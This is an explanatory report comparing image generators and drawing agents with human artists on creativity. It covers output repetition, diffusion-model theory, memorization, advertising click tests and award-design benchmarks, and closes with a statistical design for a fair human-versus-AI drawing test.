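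The starting shapes do not explain this repetition. Each model used a given shape only five times, so GPT-6 Astra's 36 snails came from at least eight shapes and Mistral Large 3's 75 robots from at least fifteen. The unfamiliar drawing commands do not explain Luna's habit of using "cosmic" in titles either, since it still used the word in 79 of 150 titles when it drew with SVG code.

Raters had little chance to notice the snails. If the researchers spread the drawings evenly across the batches, only about one rater in three saw a GPT-6 Astra snail, and about one in twenty saw two.

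The researchers did not count the most common subject in the people's drawings, so these percentages can't be compared directly with people's. People repeat themselves too, which is why the Torrance manual lists common answers. The categories also differ in breadth. "Face" covers far more drawings than "snail", and a picture with a "cosmic" title may show a fish or a clock. The closest human comparison is the count in *Pencils to Pixels*, where adults covered far more subjects than DALL-E 2.

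A model's drawings can also be unusual by human standards but still repetitive. GPT-6 Astra's drawings were on average 3.5 standard deviations further from the human corpus than a typical human drawing, but about a quarter of them were snails.

### Repetition in image generators

De Rosa Palmini, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation*, measured repetition in four generators with an index that takes account of how evenly pictures spread over categories. If πc is the share of pictures in category c, the effective number of categories is

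N = 1 / Σ πc²

The effective number of categories equals 1 when every picture falls in one category. Nine pictures of snails and one of a fish give 1 / (0.81 + 0.01) ≈ 1.2, while five of each give 2. The ten people with the semicircle score about 7.1. On PainterBench, Mistral Large 3 could score at most about 4 and GPT-6 Astra at most about 16, even if neither ever repeated a subject other than its most common one.

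The team wrote 140 prompts, such as "a successful person" and "an unsuccessful person", and used four models to generate 50 images each per prompt. A vision-language model described all 28,000 images, and software grouped the descriptions into 56 kinds of situation. The effective number of situations, a measure of variety, averaged only about 3.5 per prompt. For success, 63% of the images showed a man in a suit at an office desk. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was the most varied at 5.3, while FLUX.2, Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored between 2.7 and 3.1.

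De Rosa Palmini and colleagues compared the models with people in a cross-cultural survey who listed typical situations where each value mattered to them. The people's answers reached 15.2 effective situations, while the models averaged 3.46. Part of that gap comes from the design. People wrote phrases such as "academic examination" instead of drawing, and asking when success matters invites a wider range of answers than asking for a picture of a successful person.

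GPT Image 2 also repeats itself. *Mine, Sample, Render* (Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic, 2026) gave it 50 everyday captions, such as one about a cat curled up next to a teddy bear, and generated ten images from each. The paper measured variety with the Vendi score, which is like an effective number but uses similarities between pictures instead of categories. The score runs from 1 for ten identical images to 10 for ten unrelated ones. GPT Image 2 averaged 2.16, while two rival generators averaged 3.25 and 3.77. Some similarity is correct, because all ten images should show what the caption describes. *ACVA-Bench* (2026) used looser prompts, and GPT Image 2 still returned to rings and hearts for "marriage" and to open arms or released birds for "freedom", although the paper gives only three images of each.

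Real photographs provide a baseline for how much variety a caption allows. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) compared photographs with images that older research models had generated for the same labels or captions. The photographs were more varied at every sample size. At 20,000 images, they scored 54.2 on a diversity index, while the best model came close at 50.0 and the worst scored 17.0. The gap widened as the sample grew, so a small test can make a model look more varied than it is.

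### What happens when models look at their own pictures

Repetition can build up when one model's output becomes another's input. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, had Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) draw a picture from a text, had the captioning model LLaVA describe it, and gave the description back to SDXL as the next prompt. They ran this loop for 100 rounds from each of 100 very different starting texts, at seven settings of the captioner's randomness, for 700 runs in total.

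One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents, moved to people reading in a library, then to the library itself, and ended with a luxurious red room. Most of the drift came early, and the size of each change levelled off after about 20 rounds. The researchers grouped the 700 final texts into 12 clusters, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors, and called the result "visual elevator music".

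The claim that all runs reached nearly identical pictures is too strong. Clustering software returns groups even when the data have no natural ones, and some of these groups were broad, such as sports scenes or domestic scenes with food. The loop is also a harsh test, because a short caption leaves out most of a picture in every round.

The captioner probably matters more than the image generator. The team repeated the experiment with four generators and four captioners. The choice of captioner explained 13.6% of the variance in how much the text changed at each step, while the choice of generator explained 0.2%. But these figures don't measure where the changes lead.

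Variety also shrinks when people copy each other in a chain. Hintze and colleagues cite the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people reproduce stories and images from memory, each working from the previous person's version, and found that the content drifted toward what people expected. They argue that the AI loops lose much more variety, but they ran no human chains for comparison.

### One person or a population?

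Whether a repeated snail counts against a model depends on the claim being tested. A researcher who wants to know what many users will receive should compare independent runs with a population of people, because each user makes a separate request. If a thousand people gave GPT-6 Astra the PainterBench task, about 240 of them would get a snail, whereas a thousand human illustrators would be very unlikely to favor one animal so heavily. This comparison matters partly because Zhou and Lee found that the average novelty of subjects fell among artists who adopted AI tools.

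A test of whether a model can be as inventive as one creative person should compare it with one person's series of drawings. A person who has just drawn a snail remembers it and can choose something else, but each PainterBench run started with no memory of the others. A fair comparison would show the model its own earlier drawings.

Triaridis and colleagues tested something close to this. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote ten versions of each caption, and GPT Image 2 turned them into pictures. In one condition, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the versions in separate calls, much as ten separate users might. In another, it wrote all ten together, with the aim of making them differ.

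| How GPT Image 2 got its prompt | Vendi score (maximum 10) |
|---|---|
| Caption alone | 2.16 |
| Ten separate rewrites | 3.19 |
| Ten rewrites written together | 4.32 |
| Details sampled from real photographs | 6.73 |

The model repeated itself less when it could see the whole set, so part of the repetition comes from running it without memory. The team's own method increased variety the most. It uses a collection of real photographs to work out which details vary and how often, then picks a random combination of those details and asks the generator to render it, so the extra variety comes from the photographs rather than the model.

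Asking a model for variety can also lower the quality of its work. The team had GPT-6 Astra design working folding chairs in 3D, 20 in separate runs and 20 in one continuing session where each chair had to differ from the one before. The chairs from the continuing session varied more, but their average quality score was 71, compared with 82 for the separate runs. Chairs designed with details sampled from 160 existing chair designs varied most and scored 84. AI models made all these judgments, so the results are weak evidence of what people would think.

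### Why a diffusion model does not simply copy

Ten snails can all be new pictures, in the sense that none reproduces a training image. For a diffusion model even this needs explaining, because a perfectly trained one would produce only copies. Predicting the noise in a picture amounts to estimating which way to move it, and for a picture x at a given stage the ideal direction is

direction(x) = (1/σ²) Σ wᵢ (xᵢ − x)

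Here xᵢ is training image i, dimmed to match that stage, σ² is the variance of the noise, and wᵢ is the probability that x is a noisy version of image i. As x gets closer to one training image, that image's weight grows and it pulls x more strongly. Eventually one image's weight is almost 1, and x turns into that image.

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain how real networks avoid this. They studied convolutional networks, whose design restricts them to changing each pixel based only on the patch around it, using the same rule everywhere in the picture. Each patch therefore moves toward whichever training patch it most resembles, from any training image and any position. The finished picture is a mosaic of patches that fit their neighbors.

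Their simplest example has a training set of two images, one all black and one all white. A perfect model could produce only those two. A model that works only on three-by-three-pixel patches can produce any picture in which every pixel has the same color as most of its patch, such as one with a black half and a white half. The number of such pictures grows exponentially with the size of the image.

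Kamb and Ganguli turned the theory into formulas and compared their output with that of trained networks that started from the same noise. They fitted only the patch size at each stage. On small images of digits, clothes, objects and faces, the formulas predicted individual pictures with a median r² of 0.94 to 0.96 for the best-matching networks, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. The formulas also reproduced the three-legged trousers that the networks produced. In the last stages, each pixel depends only on others within about five pixels, so the process has no way to enforce the right number of legs.

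The theory fit less closely for a network with attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence each other. Its median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a formula that only copies. Stable Diffusion uses attention and works on compressed images, so the theory can describe it only roughly. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the theory to diffusion models that work with discrete tokens. The theory doesn't apply to PainterBench's drawing agents.

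### What Google claimed in July 2026

*Towards demystifying the creativity of diffusion models* (Chen, 2026) uses "creativity" to mean producing data that are not in the training set, and argues that it results from networks learning a blurred version of the ideal direction. Creative Bloq's *Google thinks maths proves its AI is genuinely creative… but is it?* reported that Google had proved mathematically that image generators invent new images instead of copying. That is a broader claim than the one in the original blog post of July 15, 2026, by Zhengdao Chen, a research scientist at Google.

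Chen's example has two training points, +1 and −1. Late in the process, the ideal direction switches sharply near 0. With σ = 0.2, a point at 0.1 belongs to +1 with probability

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × 0.1 / 0.04)) ≈ 0.99

so it moves almost straight to +1, and a point at −0.1 goes to −1. Networks have trouble learning such a steep switch, partly because of weight decay, a routine training setting that discourages large weights. They learn a gentler slope instead. Points near the middle then move more slowly and come to rest somewhere between −1 and +1, where there was no training example.

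Realistic images occupy a thin region within the space of all possible pixel patterns. Chen argues that the blurring slows movement along that region, toward particular training images, but hardly affects movement into it. The result can be both realistic and new, unlike an average of pixels, which would look like a double exposure.

The paper behind the post, *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025), presents the idea as a hypothesis and works mainly with training data that lie along a single line. The post describes itself as only an initial effort and reports no experiment on Google's own image generators, although Creative Bloq illustrated its article with a picture from one of them, Nano Banana. Google did not claim that its AI is creative in the way an artist is.

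Creative Bloq objects that finding a point between training images is geometry, not self-expression. It argues that Van Gogh's skies came from Japanese prints, illness and years of experiment, and that Monet painted Rouen Cathedral 30 times to see how light changed it. Like Runco's argument, this is about how a picture was made, so it does not settle how original the picture looks. Monet's series would also score only 1/30 for distinct categories, so a low variety score is weak evidence against an individual artist's creativity.

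A stronger objection is that a point between two pictures of snails is probably another picture of a snail. Both theories explain how a picture can differ from every training image, but neither shows that its idea is unusual or that the next picture will have a different one. Kamb and Ganguli also found that small convolutional networks do something close to stitching fragments together, although Creative Bloq credits the mathematics with correcting the belief that generators work this way.

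### Copying does happen

Image models can still copy, even if a theory explains why they usually don't. Kamb and Ganguli cite two 2023 studies, by Gu and colleagues and by Somepalli and colleagues, that observed memorization in trained diffusion models.

In the formula for the ideal direction, a picture that appears k times in the training data has k times the combined weight before the weights are scaled to add up to 1, so copying should be more likely for widely reproduced pictures than for rare ones. Fine-tuning on a small set also risks copying, because a network can learn a few examples more exactly than millions. Rondini and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on their participants' drawings, so in a study like theirs it is worth checking whether any generated picture reproduces a participant's sketch.

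To check whether a generated picture is new, researchers need to find the training image closest to it. Outsiders can rarely do this for commercial generators, because the developers keep the training data secret. Human judges cannot replace this check, since they will rate a copied picture as highly original if they have never seen the source.

### Pushing a generator toward unusual pictures

Ordinary training rewards a model for matching its data, which favors typical pictures. Song and Elgammal (2026), in *Creative Image Generation with Diffusion Models*, try to counter this by defining a creative picture as an improbable one. Their method adjusts Kandinsky 2.1, an open generator that first turns a prompt into an image vector and then renders the vector as a picture:

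1. The program makes 5,000 image vectors for a plain prompt such as "a photo of a vehicle" and fits a bell-shaped distribution to them, which describes the model's typical vehicles.
2. It then changes the vector for the word "vehicle" and a small LoRA correction to the model, step by step, so that new pictures become less probable under that distribution.
3. A penalty keeps the picture's vector close to the meaning of the original prompt.
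4. Every 25 steps, a multimodal language model answers whether the picture still shows a vehicle, and the run stops if the answer is no.

Strange pictures begin to appear within 50 steps, or less than two minutes. The search sometimes settled on images that people found unappealing, so Song and Elgammal added a way to mark such regions and steer later runs away from them. The method makes pictures less typical but not necessarily more varied, because it doesn't prevent the adjusted generator from making the same strange vehicle repeatedly.

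To test the idea with people, Song and Elgammal chose the subject "alien", switched off the safeguards in steps 3 and 4, and ran the process from five random starts. People rated the pictures' creativity from 0 to 5 as the process went on. They found the first pictures dull. Scores then rose to about 4 before falling to 0 as the pictures moved too far from the typical alien.

This matches an old idea in the psychology of art, that people like moderate novelty better than either none or too much. It also shows how far quality can fall when a method pushes for novelty and nothing holds the picture to its subject. Song and Elgammal say their safeguards preserve visual fidelity, but this experiment ran without them, so the ratings don't show how much quality the full method keeps.

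## Do image models match professionals in advertising and design?

Image generators are strongest at producing finished pictures, which are what advertisers and designers pay for. A drawing test based on an abstract shape allows only a few plain lines, while an advertisement can use color, lighting, lettering and realistic detail. Companies also buy pictures for a purpose, so researchers can measure whether a picture worked, for example by counting clicks.

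By early 2024, the best generators could already match or beat some paid work by freelancers, a stock photographer and individual designers on appeal and clicks. In a November 2026 comparison with award-winning designs, all six generators scored lower on originality than the human work.

### Seven generators against marketing images

Hartmann, Exner and Domdey (2025) asked in *The power of generative marketing* whether AI can make "superhuman" marketing images. They ran three studies with seven generators released between October 2023 and February 2024.

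The first study began with 2,400 human-made images, 300 from each of eight collections. Four collections came from companies and four from users, so half of the human-made images were not professional work. A program described each image in words, and the generators made 10,320 new pictures from the descriptions. Ten people recruited online rated each image from 1 to 7 for quality and realism. The aesthetics scores came from a neural network that predicts how attractive people find a picture.

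The second study gave freelancers and the generators the same four briefs for Red Bull ads. Each of 1,575 people then saw one picture and answered questions about it, including how creative the ad was. The third study ran banner ads on Meta's advertising platform and measured the click-through rate, the share of ad displays that led to a click.

In the table, the first three columns of numbers give each generator's difference from the human-made images in points on a seven-point scale.

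| Generator | Quality | Realism | Ad creativity | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | −0.04 | −0.53 | +0.42 | 0.80% |
| Midjourney v6 | +0.09 | −0.11 | +0.17 | 0.54% |
| Imagine (Meta) | +0.06 | −0.22 | −0.09 | 0.54% |
| Imagen 2 | +0.02 | −0.24 | −0.25 | 0.51% |
| Firefly 2 | +0.16 | −0.09 | +0.06 | 0.49% |
| Realistic Vision | +0.10 | +0.07 | −0.74 | 0.43% |
| SDXL Turbo | −0.13 | −0.29 | −0.56 | 0.40% |
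| *Human-made images* | | | | 0.52–0.53% |

Four of the seven generators significantly beat the human images on quality, by at most 0.16 points. All seven beat them on aesthetics, but only Realistic Vision, a model fine-tuned for photorealism, beat them on realism. The Technical University of Munich's *The Power of Generative AI in Visual Marketing* (2024) reports that AI images "consistently scored higher" on both quality and realism. The realism claim is wrong for six of the seven generators.

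The first study tested how well generators carry out an idea, because every description came from a picture a person had composed. Rondini and colleagues' Human-Inspired condition gave Stable Diffusion similar help in only a word or two.

The second study is closer to a test of creativity because the freelancers and the generators worked from the same briefs. DALL-E 3 was the only generator that people rated significantly more creative than the freelancers. Four others did not differ significantly from the freelancers, and two scored lower.

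Three freelancers made the four human images, at $100 each. Hartmann and colleagues hired them through a freelancing website based on their reviews, above-average bids and written promises not to use AI. The freelancers' profiles listed rates of $15 to $30 an hour. One delivered an image of a lime-flavored can when the brief asked for mint, and another sent an illustration instead of a photorealistic selfie. A client would normally send such work back, but the team allowed no revisions so that people and generators each had one attempt.

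These freelancers represent inexpensive commissioned work, and the researchers suggest testing generators against advertising agencies next. The study also had only four human images. The large number of raters makes each picture's score precise, but three other freelancers might have scored quite differently.

### What a higher click rate shows

For the banner test, a marketing expert with 25 years of experience bought a $9 stock photo of two hands holding puzzle pieces against a sunset, from a photographer whose account offered more than 4,500 images. The generators again worked from a description of the photo, and each made one picture.

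DALL-E 3's picture got 133 clicks from 16,579 showings, and the stock photo got 98 from 18,531 in the same campaign. That is a lead of about 50%, but it comes from 35 extra clicks. The uncertainty of such a ratio depends mainly on the number of clicks. On a logarithmic scale, its standard error is about

√(1/133 + 1/98) ≈ 0.13

which puts the true lead somewhere between 17% and 97% with 95% confidence. The estimate is probably on the high side because DALL-E 3 was the best of seven. Three of the others did about as well as the photo, and three did somewhat or clearly worse.

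The test also compared one picture with one photo, and both used the photographer's idea. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that DALL-E 3's version did better because viewers saw the hands from their own point of view and could imagine holding the pieces. If so, the clicks reflect a better composition of an existing idea.

In a later study, *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence to Create Visual Content in Digital Advertising*, Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura combined an image generator with two neural networks, one predicting an ad's performance and the other whether it suited the brand. They tested the system in a live Instagram campaign for an outdoor-activities company. Its pictures averaged a click-through rate of 0.98%, compared with 0.65% for a professional designer's, according to INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026).

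The main test had only one designer, although the headline uses the plural "designers". The system also learned from field tests which pictures worked. If the designer had no such feedback, part of the gap comes from information that a person could have used too. Eighteen months later, pictures from the system, which had not been retrained, reached 3.38% against 3.24% for the company's new human-designed campaign. The system's lead had shrunk from about 50% to about 4%.

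Other field evidence also favors AI-generated ads, but only under some conditions. NYU Stern summarizes a study in which ads made entirely by generative AI got up to 19% more clicks than ads by human experts, while using AI to modify the experts' ads brought no significant improvement. *AI in disguise* covers more than 16 billion showings of display ads by over 7,000 advertisers. Ads with AI-generated images got higher click-through rates than ads with human-made images, but only when the AI images did not look AI-generated.

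### Against award-winning designs

*DesignTaste* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets a much higher human standard. It uses 100 posters from a competition for Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and 303 works from the 2026 ADC Annual Awards, an international design competition that covers packaging, books, illustration and other fields.

For each work, the language model GPT-6.1 Sol wrote a brief that gave the subject and purpose but not the appearance. One brief was for a poster announcing a swimming parade on Vienna's Danube Canal and making clear that swimmers needed a ticket. Six generators each made one picture from each brief. GPT-6.1 Sol then scored every picture and every winning work separately, without being told who had made it. The table shows the scores converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

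| Source | Posters, overall | Posters, originality | ADC works, overall | ADC works, originality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Award-winning works* | 78.3 | 77.2 | 80.3 | 80.2 |
| ArtArk | 79.6 | 71.4 | 80.7 | 75.8 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | 75.8 | 63.6 | 79.7 | 74.0 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 75.2 | 65.4 | 77.0 | 72.4 |
| GPT Image 2 | 75.1 | 62.9 | 79.5 | 73.3 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 Flare | 74.7 | 61.5 | 78.1 | 70.7 |
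| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 72.4 | 61.8 | 72.6 | 65.3 |

All six generators scored below the winners on originality, for both the posters and the ADC works. On the posters, all six scored higher than the winners on visual organization, which covers composition, spacing and the order in which a viewer notices things. ArtArk has a small overall lead when originality counts for 30% of the total, but loses it if originality counts for more than about 43% on the posters or 36% on the ADC works. If originality counted for half the total, as the standard definition of creativity might suggest, every generator would trail the winners on both sets.

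The study's weak point is its judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, because no designers checked its scores. When Rondini and colleagues used an older model, GPT-4o, without examples, its ratings agreed least with people's on originality. ArtArk's lead needs particular caution because the team that reported it released its code through an account named ArtArk-AI, which suggests a connection with the model. That connection would not explain why ArtArk also lost on originality.

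Using a single picture for each work also distorted the comparison. The judge saw only the first image on a winner's award page, which might be a detail or a film still. All six generators outscored the winners in experiential design, where the work may be a space that visitors walk through, but trailed them in illustration and packaging, where one image shows much more of the work. Experiential design had only four tasks, compared with 33 for illustration and 32 for packaging, but the pattern suggests that the overall scores overstate the generators' performance.

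### Professionals disagree about taste

Designers might not have settled the matter either, because they often disagree about what looks good. Contra, a network of independent creative workers, measured this disagreement in *The Human Creativity Benchmark*. Twenty-eight professionals judged AI output in five fields: advertising images, brand images, product videos, landing pages and desktop apps. In each field, they judged four models over three phases. In ideation they looked for a promising direction, in mockup they wanted it developed, and in refinement they wanted small corrections to nearly finished work.

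The judges compared outputs in pairs and rated each from 1 to 5 on how well it followed the prompt, how usable it was and how appealing it looked. They agreed more on whether an output followed the prompt than on its appeal. They all made similar complaints about unreadable text and broken layouts, but one judge called an advertising image "editorial and stylish" and another thought it looked cheap.

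Contra reports agreement as Kendall's W, which is 1 when all judges rank the outputs identically. With m judges, the average correlation between two judges' rankings is

r = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

For advertising images, agreement among the professional judges (Kendall's W) rose from 0.345 in ideation to 0.549 in refinement. With five judges, that means the average correlation between two judges' rankings rose from about 0.18 to 0.44. The professionals therefore agreed least when judging early ideas, the phase closest to a creativity test. For landing pages, W fell from 0.484 to 0.333, because by refinement every model produced an acceptable page and personal preference decided the ranking.

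Averaging can hide this kind of disagreement. If two judges give a picture 5 and two give it 1, it averages 3, the same as a picture that all four rate 3. Contra argues that such splits are real differences in taste that developers should preserve, but some may be noise. Having the same judges rate the pictures again some weeks later would help tell the two apart, since a judge with settled taste should give similar ratings both times.

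The best model also depended on the phase. For advertising images, GPT Image 1.5 won most often in ideation and mockup, and Seedream 4.5 won most often in refinement. According to the paper, no model led all three phases in any field, but in its reported results Google's Gemini 3 image model had the highest win rate in all three for brand images.

### A score of 8.78 without a human standard

The benchmark ranks AI models against one another and includes no finished work by professionals for comparison. The same is true of *Qwen-Image-Bench*, from Alibaba's Qwen team, in which human experts gave GPT Image 2 a score of 8.78 out of 10 for creative generation.

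Human work does not necessarily score at the top of a rating scale, so a score of 8.78 does not by itself show near-human quality. In *DesignTaste*, even the award-winning posters averaged 7.7 out of 10 for originality.

The "creative generation" category also covers more than originality, including storyboards, product design and spelling words correctly inside a picture. Text accuracy separated the 18 generators more sharply than any of the other 55 criteria in the scores from the benchmark's automated judge, so a generator can rise in the creative ranking by spelling better.

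The prompts also supply much of the content. Language models drafted them, professional artists discarded or rewrote the weak ones, and half of the final 1,000 are long descriptions. A generator that follows such a prompt well can carry out detailed instructions, which is useful in a studio, but this doesn't show whether it could have come up with the idea.

### Is a useful picture a creative one?

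Commercial success arguably counts as evidence of creativity, because creative work must be effective as well as original, and an advertisement that nobody responds to is ineffective, however striking it is. Clicks measure one kind of effect on people who aren't thinking about a study, and they don't depend on a judge's idea of what "creative" means.

But clicks measure only that half of the definition, and an ordinary picture can get them. The *AI in disguise* result suggests that AI images do best when they pass for the images people are used to seeing. Daviet and Nishimura's system kept a small lead after 18 months by relying on what had worked before, which makes sense in advertising but may be the opposite of originality.

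A higher creativity rating also doesn't guarantee better commercial results. People rated DALL-E 3's Red Bull pictures as more creative than the freelancers', but the two sets produced almost the same intention to buy the drink. According to NYU Stern, telling people that an ad was AI-made cut its click-through rate by 31.5%, even though the picture was the same. This label bias also affects ratings of art.

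Usability has a similar limit. *TASTE* (2026) asked the ten professional designers who judged its AI-generated graphics to look for assets that "function as real, usable design work". A plain, legible price list meets that standard. Contra's professionals seem to have judged in a similar way, treating usability as a minimum, then preferring outputs that followed the prompt, and using visual appeal to settle close contests. A designer who followed the brief competently could do well at every step without a new idea.

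## What would a fair test require?

A fair test starts with a claim that the results could contradict. "Human-level" can mean matching average people, artists, the best individuals or the variety of work a whole population produces. Each claim needs a different comparison group and pass mark, so researchers should choose their claims before collecting data. Otherwise they can report whichever one the results support.

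*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes human-level performance, which means scoring as well as people, from human-like performance, which means giving a similar spread of answers and making similar errors. The claims about average people, artists and the best individuals concern human-level performance. The claim about variety is closer to human-like performance because it compares the whole range of ideas.

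Ying and colleagues also argue that researchers who call a result human-like should measure real people. When Ying's team gave questions from nine AI benchmarks to 117 people, the answers matched the official ones only 69.7% of the time on average. Many teams never measure people, or give too little detail about the human test for anyone to judge it. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmark reports and found a human baseline in 49, and only one of those stated a time limit. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, developers should report the number of human participants and any important differences between the human and AI tests. Studies of creativity could adopt the same rule.

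### The same shapes and the same chance to have ideas

People and models should start their drawings from the same new shapes, because a published shape may be in a model's training data, along with pictures that people have made from it. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender wrote programs to generate new shapes for PainterBench, and any team could do the same. New shapes have no published norms, so the team must also collect new human drawings.

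*CogGym* (2026), a platform for comparing people and models on psychology experiments, gives each model the same instructions, stimuli and response options that people saw. The team also repeats the experiments with new participants and drops any experiment whose human results prove unreliable.

People and AI systems also need a stage for coming up with ideas. A person or a drawing agent could list what the shape suggests, choose an idea and draw it. An image generator would need a language model for the first two steps. A fixed listing stage may hamper artists who think by sketching, so the instructions should allow rough drawings as well as lists.

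The model should also be able to see its earlier drawings, since people remember theirs. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) similarly kept each ChatGPT-4o "participant" in one chat across verbal tasks.

Since time limits mean little for a model, each side should decide when a drawing is finished and submit one drawing per shape. The team should report the time spent, abandoned attempts, computation and cost. In PainterBench, the average output per drawing ranged from 407 tokens (short chunks of text) for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite to 22,546 for Muse Spark 1.3. GPT-6 Astra got the highest creativity ratings with about 2,300 tokens, while Muse Spark came seventh.

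A bonus for the most original drawings would discourage people from rushing, and the researchers should tell everyone, including the model, that originality counts.

The team should keep every submitted drawing, including those that don't use the shape, and let the judges mark them down. If it must exclude some, it should apply the same written rule to people and models. Eisenmann and colleagues registered their rules in advance, including one to replace any participant who left two or more prompts blank.

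### Current models and effort on the prompt

Researchers should test the strongest models available when the study begins and record the exact versions. They can use practice shapes to choose models and prompts, then fix both before the real test. If they try ten prompts on the real shapes and report only the best result, luck will raise the model's score.

A model may score poorly because of how researchers prompted it. Ying and colleagues cite Firestone's distinction between performance, what a system does on a test, and competence, what it is able to do. Vague instructions can hide competence in people too, so researchers should try out the human instructions on pilot participants and give people any advice included in the model's prompt.

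A test with a heavily tuned prompt measures what a skilled user can get from a model, rather than what most users will get with a plain one. The team should say which kind of prompt it used, how many versions it tried and how long that took. With enough money, it could test both kinds.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering a model's temperature to make it more consistent, because this changes the behavior being measured. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its output, so lowering it in a creativity test could also make the model repeat itself more.

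### Matching the medium or leaving it free

Restricting people and image models to plain black lines hides most clues to whether a person or a model made an image, and it leaves less polish for judges to reward. But it handicaps models and painters whose strengths are color, light and texture.

People and AI systems should work in the same medium in the main test, since its purpose is to compare ideas. People and agents can draw on the same kind of screen with strokes of the same width, and people should have the line and circle tools that agents have. An image generator can't draw this way, so its pictures would have to go through a filter that reduces them to lines. The human drawings should go through the same filter, so that any distortion affects both.

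A separate round could let artists use any materials and models produce any kind of picture. This would show what artists and models can do at their best, but the judges would not really be blind. Because the two rounds answer different questions, averaging their results would obscure both answers.

Titles can also reveal whether a person or an AI made a picture. In PainterBench, agents' titles averaged 6.1 words and people's 2.3. Given one title of each kind, a simple classifier using only length would pick out the agent's 88% of the time, and one using meaning would do so 97% of the time. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender hid the titles from raters, which avoids this problem but loses any idea that the title carries. Limiting everyone's titles to three words would preserve some of that information. The study of semantic networks removed smaller clues, replacing the hyphens in ChatGPT-4o's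 answers with commas and deleting phrases such as "time is up!" before experts saw them.

### Who should judge, and what they should score

Online raters can represent the public, and artists or art teachers are more likely to recognize a cliché. A test should use both and report their ratings separately. If the two groups disagree, the model reaches human level for one audience but not the other. Experts cost more, so they could judge only a random fifth of the drawings.

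The number of raters per drawing should come from a pilot. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender aimed for a reliability of at least 0.75 for the average rating. If r is the correlation between two raters, that takes

k = 3(1 − r) / r

raters, rounded up. Their pilot on 30 drawings gave r = 0.33 for creativity, which would need seven raters. But a pilot that small is imprecise, so they used the low end of its uncertainty, 0.21, and recruited twelve. The caution paid off, because raters agreed less in the full study than in the pilot, and seven of them would have given a reliability of only about 0.70.

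Originality and effectiveness need separate scores, ideally from separate raters, because a rater's overall impression of a drawing tends to affect every score they give it. One group could rate how unusual the idea is, and another could say whether they can tell what the drawing shows or find a meaning in it. Using two groups doubles the number of raters.

Every rater should see the same mix of human and AI work, and a separate group should guess which drawings came from AI.

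### How much information a set of drawings carries

Because drawings by the same person resemble each other in quality, they carry less information than the same number of drawings by different people. The design effect measures this loss, and its square root is the factor by which the standard error grows. For m drawings per person with a correlation of r between them, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

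Medical researchers use the same formula. *The Kids FACE FEARS Pragmatic Randomized Trial*, a trial of treatments for childhood anxiety, planned four assessments and assumed a correlation of 0.5. This gave a design effect of 2.5, so the trial needed a sample 2.5 times as large.

Suppose 27 artists make twelve drawings each and the correlation between drawings by the same artist is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.3 = 4.3, so the 324 drawings give as much information about artists in general as 324 / 4.3 ≈ 75 drawings by 75 different artists. Doubling the number of drawings per artist to 24 would raise this only to 82, while doubling the number of artists to 54 would raise it to 151. However many drawings each artist made, 27 artists could not provide more information than 27 / 0.3 = 90 drawings by different artists.

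Treating related test questions as independent makes results look more certain than they are. For DROP, a reading test with about 9,600 questions on 588 passages, Miller reports a standard error of 0.44 when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he accounted for questions about the same passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

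A mixed model can handle several kinds of resemblance at once. For a drawing test it would be

rating = average + group + drawer + shape + drawing + rater + error

"Group" is the difference between people and the model, which the study is meant to estimate. The other terms account for differences in drawers' talent, shapes' difficulty, individual drawings' quality and raters' generosity. The software estimates how much each of these varies and widens the uncertainty around the group difference accordingly. The analysis should also let the group difference vary from shape to shape, because a model might do well on closed curves and badly on loose lines.

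For a model, the closest match to one person drawing is a session, meaning one complete run through the shapes with memory of the earlier drawings. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) took this approach, comparing 97 people with 50 complete runs of a 30-task battery by each of three models.

Two hundred sessions of one model should not be counted as 200 artists, because they provide no evidence about other models. Eisenmann and colleagues included a term for each participant when they compared artists with laypeople, but dropped it for GPT-4o because the model was only one "participant". A claim about AI models in general would need many models, each counted as one participant. Limiting the claim to a named model is more practical.

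The choice of prompt raises the same issue. Suppose that rewording the prompt typically shifts a model's average by 0.2 standard deviations. A study that used five wordings to draw conclusions about prompts in general would have an added uncertainty of 0.2 / √5 ≈ 0.09, which is more than the combined uncertainty from the 200 people and 200 sessions in the protocol below. Using one fixed prompt removes this uncertainty, but the conclusion then applies only to that prompt.

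### How many people are enough

Even an analysis that allows for all this can miss a real difference if the groups are small. The smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, follows from a formula that Miller gives for comparing models. For two separate groups of n people it becomes

d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

in standard deviations of people's average scores. With 26 people per group, d ≈ 0.78, so the study will probably detect only differences of about 0.8 or more. If each person makes twelve drawings with a correlation of 0.3, their averages vary 0.6 times as much as single drawings, so this equals about 0.47 standard deviations of single drawings.

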